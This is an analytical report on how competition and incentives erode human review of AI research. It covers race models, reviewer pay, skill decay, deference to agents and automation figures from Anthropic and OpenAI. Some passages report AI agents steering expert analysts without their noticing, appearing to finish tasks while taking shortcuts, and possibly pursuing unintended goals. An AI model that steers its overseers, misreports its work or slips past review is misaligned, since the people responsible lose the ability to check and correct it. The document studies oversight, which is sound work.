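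Better safety tools reduce risk if companies are already performing as well as they can, because they can't trade the added safety for more performance. A small safety breakthrough therefore helps most when companies were giving up almost no performance for safety, and may help least when they were already fairly careful. A company that still has human approval steps it could remove is in the latter situation.

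A company may also need to spend more to keep a more capable system equally safe, which *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes as a "safety tax". For example, more productive agents give human reviewers more to check.

### What keeps companies cooperating

The two-company game has only one round, but real companies release models year after year and can respond to one another. Askell and colleagues say cooperation is more likely when companies trust others to cooperate, gain a lot if everyone cooperates (50 each in the game), lose little if a rival cheats (the careful company falls to 20), gain little by cheating (60 instead of 50) and lose a lot if everyone cheats (30 each).

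Trust makes no difference in a single round, because each company does better by dropping its gates whatever its rival does, but it matters when the game repeats. Suppose the companies play every month and value next month's payoff at 90% of this month's. Each keeps its gates until it discovers that the other has dropped them, and then drops its own for good. A company that secretly drops its gates gains 10 a month until its rival finds out and loses 20 a month afterwards, so cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than ten months. If the companies valued next month's payoff at only 30% of this month's, perhaps because the race might soon be over, cheating would be worthwhile even if the rival found out after a month.

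Rivals cannot easily tell whether a company's reviews are substantive, because a rubber-stamped review leaves the same signatures in the log as a substantive one. Ten months may be too short to discover rubber-stamping.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse a richer version of the repeated game in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, up to a maximum speed of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. *Racing* means developing at full speed, and *pacing* means staying level with safety. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

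A firm that paces alone gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α. If both firms pace, each gives up only (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its rival's progress slows too. These two amounts are also the cut-offs for the hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's main result. Below the lower cut-off, firms race and joint pacing cannot last. Above the higher one, racing by both firms is not stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival races. Between them, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

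With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.8, a shared norm could move the firms from racing to pacing, and neither would want to break it if the other kept to it. At 0.3, the firms would rather race, so a voluntary agreement would not last even if the public badly needed one. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own losses from a disaster, and note that firms would pace more readily if they also bore losses to society.

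Secrecy makes cooperation harder in this model as well. If a firm can use a new AI model internally for some time before its rival sees it, it can build a lead before the rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing therefore lasts only if this delay is short enough. Visibility helps here because firms can respond to cheating, whereas public information does not help in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

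Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that divide their computing power between research and other uses while AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing top human experts. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff extends it to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way and most of the benefit is lost. Gan also finds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

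The size of these effects depends on assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, and finds that competition explains most of the speed. With 25% in place of 75%, competition explains less of it. The result that one company's restraint achieves far less than a common rule seems less sensitive to these assumptions, because rivals would still have their own reasons to race.

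Not every model predicts racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a country that loses the race still gets 1 − *W* if no disaster occurs, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is small, a country has little reason to risk a disaster to win. A smaller prize also gives companies less reason to take that risk in the two-company game.

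People may also not weigh the payoffs as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a repeated race. In each round, safe development moved a player forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers expected more caution at 90% than at 60% but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

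In the fullest analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last choice had been unsafe. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, and the participants were not running AI companies, so the evidence is suggestive at best. If executives behave similarly, showing them that their rivals keep their safety checks may do more good than warning them about accidents.

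### How review erodes without a rival

Even a company with no competitors could lose substantive review, because careful review becomes harder to pay for as AI improves. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this result the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication.

Suppose that checking one item carefully takes effort worth $10 to the reviewer. The company cannot see the effort, so it pays a bonus whenever the final result turns out to be right. If the agents make a mistake in 10% of items, a reviewer who approves everything still gets the bonus 90% of the time. Careful checking raises this to 100%, assuming it catches every mistake. The reviewer will make the effort only if 10% of the bonus is worth at least $10, so the bonus has to be at least $100. In general,

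bonus ≥ cost of effort / error rate

At an error rate of 1%, the bonus rises to $1,000 an item, and at 0.1% to $10,000. The company pays it on almost every item, since almost every result is right. If a missed mistake costs the company $1 million, careful review at a 0.1% error rate would save an average of $1,000 an item and take $10 of effort. But the company would have to offer a $10,000 bonus to get that effort, so it gives up on careful review. The calculation assumes that the company cannot fine reviewers for mistakes they miss. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

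Knowledge at Wharton lists three rational responses for a company: limit or delay its use of advanced AI, prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert, or rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures. A company without rivals could choose any of them, but in a race the first two mean falling behind, so competition pushes companies towards relying on the AI.

A company could pay for vigilance more cheaply by giving bonuses only when reviewers find mistakes. If one item in a thousand contained a real mistake, a $10,000 bonus for finding it would cost an average of $10 an item. But reviewers might go months without a bonus, and they would have a reason to report doubtful mistakes. A seeded-flaw test partly solves both problems. If the company plants a known fault in one item in 20 and pays $200 for each one caught, the bonuses cost at most $10 an item on average and come often.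 If the planted faults resemble real ones, the test both measures how carefully reviewers look and gives them a reason to look carefully. Knowledge at Wharton also suggests designing AI to be predictably weak at certain tasks, so that people know where to concentrate.

Pay cannot help a reviewer who has lost the skill to judge the work. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this loss. People learn when they are engaged in a task and the AI fails, and they forget when they leave the work to the AI. Let π be the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. To keep their skill, people must stay engaged in at least this share of the work:

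share = γ / (φπ + γ)

Suppose people forget a tenth as fast as they learn. If the AI fails 10% of the time, they must stay engaged in half of the work. At a failure rate of 1%, the share rises to 91%, and at 0.1% it rises to 99%. Hardly any company in a race would accept that much human involvement.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct work. If checking a correct result teaches a tenth as much as diagnosing a failure, the share at a 1% failure rate falls from 91% to 48%, and it never exceeds 50% however reliable the AI becomes. Deliberate practice could lower the share further, since a researcher who does a whole task without AI learns whether or not the AI would have failed, but practice takes time that a competitor could spend on something else.

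### Will competition remove people entirely?

Pistillo and colleagues argue that competition and better agents will drive companies to hand over the research tasks still done by humans, until no human is left in the loop. They reason from Amdahl's law that the remaining human steps limit a company's speed more and more as agents take over the rest. The lost speed matters more when a company has rivals, most of all if an early lead could become permanent. Pistillo and colleagues cite companies' own expectations that humans will be out of the loop in 2027 or 2028.

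As agents improve, human review slows small, quick studies more and more, but a human approval step before a month-long run adds almost no delay however fast the agents become. Reading everything that agents write would delay research, but no company could do it even without competitors. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates that 10,000 agents working continuously would produce about 10,000 times as much text in a day as 1,000 full-time researchers could read.

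*An early lead could become permanent.* The evidence for this is mostly AI companies' own expectations, and they have reasons to present the race to investors and governments as decisive. But if it is true, companies are under severe pressure to drop their gates. In the two-company game, the threshold for keeping gates rises in proportion to the prize, staying at four times its size. If the most a company can lose in an accident is the prize itself, it keeps its gates only if dropping them raises the chance of an accident by more than 20 percentage points. The leader might become more careful once its lead was secure, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, but it would already have dropped its gates to secure that lead.

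*Agents will be able to take over the remaining tasks.* Removing a person speeds up research only if the agents' decisions are good enough. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could waste computing power on research that does not serve the company. Because this would hurt the company as well as the public, the company has a selfish reason to keep people in charge of such decisions. That reason is weak if the company cannot detect the waste or trusts its agents. Pistillo and colleagues report that the handover to agents is least advanced in decision-making. This could mean that companies value human decisions, or only that agents are not yet good at making decisions.

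Companies compete on speed, but customers also pay for reliable products. Askell and colleagues point out that markets, reputation and liability all give companies incentives to make their products safe. They think these pressures, along with regulation, most likely explain why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can become self-fulfilling.

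The two-company game can include customers' trust. Suppose customers leave a company when they learn it has dropped its gates, so that a company that drops its gates alone has a 70% chance of winning if they don't find out and a 30% chance if they do. At *L* = 200, dropping its gates alone gains the company 10 if customers never find out and loses it 30 if they do. Both companies therefore keep their gates if the chance of discovery is above one in four.

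At present, customers are unlikely to learn often whether a developer keeps human gates in its research process. They can notice an unreliable product, but they cannot see the gates, and a product can work well for years even though nobody understood the research behind it. Askell and colleagues expect customers to know little about how risky AI systems are, and Pistillo and colleagues find that companies disclose how far they have automated research only sporadically, each by its own measures. Competition on trust therefore protects tests whose results customers can see, but it would protect human gates only if outsiders could check them. The race models cannot settle how strong this effect is because they mostly leave customers out. In Gan's model, for example, serving customers adds nothing to a company's final payoff.

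Even where competition gives companies little reason to abolish a human decision, such as whether to approve a large run, it does not make the people deciding check carefully. An executive who approves one large run a month on the advice of agents that are almost always right has the same reason to stop checking as the reviewer in the Wharton result. The company could then keep the approval requirement indefinitely without it ever stopping a run.

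## Experiments on what human review and practice preserve

An approval step is worthwhile only if the person approving still has the skill to judge the work and uses it. Models of competition need values for both, such as how quickly people forget or how many faults a reviewer catches. Experiments can measure these, but skill and output need separate tests, because an afternoon of deliberate practice can preserve skill without adding to that week's research, and a reviewer who hands every check to a second AI system may improve the research without learning anything. Researchers test whether people have kept a skill by taking the AI away and seeing how they do. They test whether people improve the output by comparing finished work with and without their involvement.

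### Skill after working with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 developers, most of them freelance or professional programmers. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks: a timer that keeps printing while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

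The developers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.010), which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. If scores follow a bell curve, a random developer from the unassisted group would outscore a random one from the assisted group about 70% of the time. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time, although all 26 developers who had it finished both tasks, while four of the other 26 did not.

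The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill a reviewer needs to find out why code is wrong. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the unassisted developers running into more errors and having to solve them alone. This fits the assumption in *The Institutional Window* that people learn mainly when they see something fail.

The assisted developers also differed a great deal from one another. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped the developers by how they had used the assistant.

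| Use of the assistant | Developers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions in the first task, then handed over the second | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
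| Asked for code, then questioned it until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The developers in the top and bottom rows both let the assistant write the code. Those who then asked questions about the code took four and a half minutes longer and scored more than twice as high. One group had four people and the other had two, and everyone chose their own method, so the difference could be because curious people learn more. If the method caused the difference, people can learn from correct work as long as they question it, and not only from failures.

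The developers in this trial were learning something new and took the quiz straight afterwards. A frontier AI developer also has to worry about experts losing skills they already have. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and co-authors (2025) studied this among 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious tissue on the screen, and the doctors then used it in some examinations and not in others.

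Budzyń and co-authors compared only the examinations done without the tool, in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop, and three months is too short to show whether the loss would grow or fade.

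*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) examines which flying skills decline first. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. They could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally does for them: keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. The study is small and has no comparison group of pilots who never used automation, so it shows which skills were weak but not how much automation weakened them.

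If AI research is similar, a researcher who has not written a training script for a year may still be able to write one but be slower to notice that a result is too good to be true. Practice at writing code would then protect the wrong skill. Spending an afternoon working out why an experiment failed, without asking an agent, would be closer to the practice the pilots lacked.

None of these researchers assigned people to regular practice and measured what it preserved, so the case for deliberate practice is inferred from what people lose, or fail to learn, without it. Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies also suggest that a rule requiring practice without AI would be hard to enforce. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did after an explicit warning. Shen and Tamkin then changed recruitment platforms and checked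 screen recordings. Researchers who want to stay good at their jobs have more reason to follow such a rule than anonymous workers on a flat fee, but deadline pressure also gives them more reason to break it.

### People who do not improve the output

Skilled people may add nothing to an AI system's work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), by Ali Merali of Yale, reports a randomised trial in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 language models of differing strength. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8%. Stronger models also produced better work on their own, but the work people handed in with their help did not improve to match, because people removed the gain while turning the model's answer into the final version.

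A reviewer who edits can do harm as well as good. Let *e* be the share of items the AI gets wrong, *q* the share of those that the reviewer puts right, and *b* the share of correct items that the reviewer spoils. After the review, the share of wrong items is

*e*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *e*)*b*

which is lower than *e* only if

*e* > *b* / (*q* + *b*)

If a reviewer fixes half of the wrong items and spoils one correct item in 20, review breaks even when the model gets 9.1% of items wrong. For a model that gets 20% wrong, review reduces the errors to 14%. For a stronger model that gets only 5% wrong, review raises the errors to 7.25%. The stronger model makes a quarter as many errors as the weaker one before review, but about half as many after it. The same reviewer can therefore go from reducing errors to adding them as models improve.

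Reviewers can do this harm only if they can change the work. At a human gate, a reviewer can only approve the work or send it back, so a bad one wastes time and lets faults through but does not add any. Merali's participants were doing the tasks with a model's help, so the trial is better evidence about people who rework an agent's output than about people who approve a training run.

Software can also influence experts' judgment. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which 50 professional mammography readers interpreted cases with and without software that marks possible tumours. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the software than without it.

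### An agent that takes sides

Pistillo and colleagues say that people may rubber-stamp agents' proposals, citing a trial in which people chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) recruited 50 professionals trained in causal inference, the statistics of working out whether one thing causes another. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board was deciding whether to expand or discontinue an advisory service for its members. The board would expand the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity.

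Analysts had to make four choices on the way, and a competent person could have gone either way on each:

- measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield for a given operating cost;
- compare farms before and after they signed up for the service, or compare farms that signed up with farms that did not and adjust for their differences;
- estimate the effect on the farms that signed up or on the whole membership;
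- count all farms equally or give large ones more weight.

*现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, as much as the board's threshold. A coin flip decided which side the agent would lean towards on each choice. The agent's hidden instructions told it to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to give way if the data clearly pointed the other way.

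Analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it, since a coin flip set the agent's side. An option's chance of being chosen was therefore about 86% when the agent favoured it and about 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069), but the agent had already shaped the result by then. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

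More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The German site KIberblick reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that none suspected somebody had assigned the agent its views, and that the analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

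Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The trial measured whether the analysts' decisions were independent, not whether they were good. The available comparison of quality favours the agent. The Chinese site IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and median times of 90 and 65 minutes. However, 新智元 notes that the analysts without AI were 11 people who had chosen to work that way. The two groups may therefore have differed from the start, and the percentages amount to about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50.

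Overall, the analysts worked faster and made fewer serious errors with an agent, but contributed little judgment of their own. That is a good result for a company that wants a sound analysis today, but a bad one if the company counts on the analyst's sign-off as a second opinion.

The damage grows when several teams use the same agent. Suppose three teams face one such decision. If each chooses at random, all three agree 25% of the time. If each instead follows the agent's lean 86% of the time, all three agree 64% of the time (0.86³ + 0.14³). Over four separate decisions, they make identical choices about once in six attempts with the agent, compared with once in 256 without it. Someone comparing the three analyses could easily take this agreement as strong confirmation.

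In real use, nobody randomly assigns an agent a side, but agents still have leanings. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent without instructions, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. But an agent with no assigned side might argue less one-sidedly, so the 86% could overstate its influence. The trial used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the method but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started.

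### Understanding, accountability and authority

Practice and hands-on work seem to protect skill, yet skilled people often add little once an AI system has done the work. The studies tested different things, which explains part of the conflict. Endoscopists working alone need their skill in every examination, but a reviewer's skill matters only if the reviewer uses it. Whether reviewers do so might depend on how well they understand the work beforehand, whether they have to answer for the decision, and whether they can reject the work.

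*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) offers evidence that prior understanding helps. In the study, 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science used the same agent on a hiring test from a large US company while thinking aloud. People who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, accepting that they would finish less. In usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic similarly finds that people who know the subject succeed more often and recover more easily from errors. Both findings are correlations, since researchers can't assign expertise at random.

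In the cooperative trial, however, neither research experience, education, nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, IT之家 reports. With 50 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. A difference between the tasks would also explain the results. An expert can recognize an invalid solution to a hiring test, but when both options are defensible, as in the cooperative trial, knowing the method well gives no reason to refuse the one the agent offers.

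Research involves both kinds of judgment. A reviewer with enough knowledge can catch the error of tuning a training recipe on its own test questions. Deciding whether a promising recipe deserves a month of computing is closer to the cooperative's problem, and expertise may give less protection there. If a company tested its reviewers only by planting clear faults in the work they check, they could score very well while following the agent on every question of direction.

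Bodkin and colleagues expect people to prepare better if an auditor may question them. They rely on Mosier and co-authors (1996), who had students and commercial pilots carry out simulated flight tasks with automated aids. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors from relying on it. They may have been more conscientious to begin with, so the comparison does not show that making people accountable would have the same effect, but it does give some support to what Bodkin and colleagues expect.

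Money at stake seems to have less effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could decline to answer difficult questions. In the first two experiments, people without access to AI advice declined in 36% and 44% of cases. Being able to consult an AI tool almost eliminated this. In a further experiment with 812 people and questions about films, putting money on the answers did not make people significantly more willing to decline. Paying for accuracy is different from requiring people to justify a decision to somebody, and film trivia is very different from research. Still, a reviewer who rejects a proposal often has to admit not knowing enough to approve it, and people with access to AI advice rarely made that kind of admission.

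Explanations given after a decision may not reveal much either. Most of the cooperative's analysts explained their choices by giving the agent's reasons. Comprehension audits forbid AI during the questioning, but an employee can repeat an argument that an agent supplied the week before. An auditor who asked only why the team chose its method would accept that answer. Asking for the best case for the rejected method would be a harder test, because the agent in the trial rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and analysts often did not ask.

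The analysts also had the authority to act on their own judgment. They led the analysis, were responsible for the recommendation and could overrule the agent. Authority was evidently not enough, though it may still be necessary. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork for the research institute Data Society in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what an agent can and cannot do, see what it is doing, can control it, and have time and authority from their employer to act. Otherwise they take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. In the laboratory, an agent repeatedly seemed to have completed a scientific task when closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. These are field observations, and Passi and Singh did not measure how often reviewers with more time or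 authority catch such problems.

None of the experiments randomly assigned which reviewers could stop work, or compared reviewers who saw the agent's recommendation first with reviewers who had to write down their own view beforehand. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest having the agent ask for the user's opinion before giving its own. In 77% of decisions in their trial, the agent stated its position before the analyst took one, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

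However, analysts who already had a view switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. That was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed, which implies a rate of about 7% without disagreement. Some may have switched because they heard a good argument, but the trial cannot distinguish them from those who merely went along. That difference would matter a great deal in a real review.

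### Applying the results to AI research

The people in these studies were programmers, doctors, pilots, analysts and consultants, and none of the researchers set out to recruit people who train frontier models. AI researchers may know better than most how language models fail, but they also work with agents all day, and a habit of trust that forms over months would not show up in an hour-long trial. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to impair learning more than the chat assistant in their trial did, because people don't have to compose questions when they use agents.

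The programming tasks took at most 35 minutes, the cooperative's analysis took about an hour, and the colonoscopy study covered six months in all. These periods are short for a company that moves most of its research to agents and needs to know what its senior people will be able to judge in two years. The company also needs to know whether someone who has lost a skill can recover it in a week or needs a year, which none of these studies tested.

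The benefit of human review that is hardest to measure is catching a rare, serious mistake. Suppose a reviewer makes each of 1,000 ordinary items slightly worse, at a cost of $100 each, and has an even chance of stopping the one item that would have cost $10 million. On average, the reviewer loses the company $100,000 and saves it $5 million. A trial that graded a few dozen ordinary items would measure only the loss. Merali's result and the arithmetic on reviewers who make work worse are therefore good reasons to drop human editing of routine work, but weak ones for dropping a human check before a decision that could go badly wrong.

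A trial would have to be very large to measure directly how well reviewers catch rare faults. It would need about 23 real faults per reviewer to distinguish one who catches 80% of faults from one who catches 40%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If one item in 1,000 has a fault, each reviewer would have to check about 23,000 items. At ten minutes an item, that would take more than 3,800 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

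Planting a fault in one item in 20 shortens this to 460 items, or 77 hours, which is the practical argument for seeded-flaw tests. However, reviewers look harder when they suspect a test, and Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how much people catch in ordinary work. A high score might therefore only show that the reviewers knew they were being tested, though a low score would still be alarming. The tests are also limited to faults that somebody thought of in advance, and a company keeps people in its research partly to catch faults that nobody anticipated.

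## What has happened to human review inside AI companies

Frontier developers publish much more about how much of their research AI does than about how well people check it. Anthropic and OpenAI report code volumes, automation levels, how long agents run and how often they succeed. Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of these figures measures whether staff understand the work, and that neither company has said what level of any figure would trigger a limit. Outsiders therefore have to judge human review from indirect evidence: the amount of work that has moved to AI, the checks companies do count, public code repositories and what researchers say.

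### How much work has moved to AI

Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. The share passed 90% by September, according to a securities filing that the news outlet Infobae covered in October 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues report the same level for November. Anthropic counts only lines it can trace to Claude. It considers the 80% figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and people did not write all the remaining lines by hand.

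The amount of code has grown as well. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and Infobae reports more than 45 times for the third quarter. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a fair measure of how much there is to read. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight hours to read eight times as much at the same pace. At 45 times, ten minutes a day would become seven and a half hours. People at Anthropic almost certainly read a much smaller share of the code than they used to, or read it much faster.

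Anthropic also rates how far Claude has automated each kind of research task, on a scale from AL0 to AL5. The share of work that Claude leads (AL4) rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and the share at AL3 or above is over 90%. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then researched how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

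Claude therefore rated Claude's contribution. Two models from the same family may share a bias, and written records probably show what an agent did more fully than what a person thought while checking it. If over 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and 26% is at AL4, at least 64% is at AL3, so a slightly more generous reading of "leads" could move a large amount of work from AL3 to AL4. If Anthropic applied the same method both times, the rise since February is better evidence than the 26% itself, because a constant bias would affect both figures.

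OpenAI reports that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in September 2026. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this figure measures running time, not discoveries or productivity. This had risen to 5.7 by November, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The ratio limits how much attention researchers can give to agents' work. A researcher who did nothing all day but supervise agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work at the September ratio, and about ten and a half at the November ratio.

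These are averages, and some people delegate far more. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's heaviest users run agents that cost up to $23,000 a day.

OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish a research task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents therefore still needed help or failed on more than half of these tasks in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and worst at writing the code that runs finished models for users (25%).

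Bodkin and colleagues call the intervention rate the closest thing to a published measure of human understanding, but not a good one. It counts a researcher who reads the code and corrects a misconception the same as one who reads nothing and types "it crashed, try again". The rate can also fall because users overlook mistakes. Anthropic found that its staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often over a year, and that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A Claude model judged each session and counted it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction, so the success rate also rises when both the user and the judge overlook a mistake.

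### Research at twice the speed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an outside estimate of how much all this has sped up research. METR is a research group that evaluates AI models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

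According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measure, an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

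METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic's pace without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate instead of twice. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

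To double the overall pace, AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast. The Redwood Research formula put the figure at about 5.3, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates four to nine. In Cotra's calculation, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast, and labour has to speed up by the square of that if computing for experiments matters as much as labour. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's guess for the present is about ten. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

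By Amdahl's law, if Anthropic's research labour as a whole now runs about ten times faster, the steps that people still carry out at their old pace can originally have taken up at most a tenth of the work, the same share as the gates in the worked project. Either reading hypotheses, checking results and deciding what to do next never took much more than a tenth of Anthropic's research labour, or people have shortened those steps. The second seems more likely, because such work used to fill much of a researcher's day. But Cotra's tenfold figure is a rough guess, and total output can grow faster than any single project speeds up, because agents can pursue other projects while one waits for a decision.

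It is unclear whether human review still limits Anthropic. In mid-2026 the company wrote that human code review had already become a bottleneck, and its agents' sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that by November METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Review may delay product code more than research, or Anthropic may have relieved the bottleneck by having Claude do more of the reviewing. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

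### Claude as reviewer

Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase for bugs, security flaws and other defects before the change can be merged. Anthropic found in a retrospective test that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service, before they reached users.

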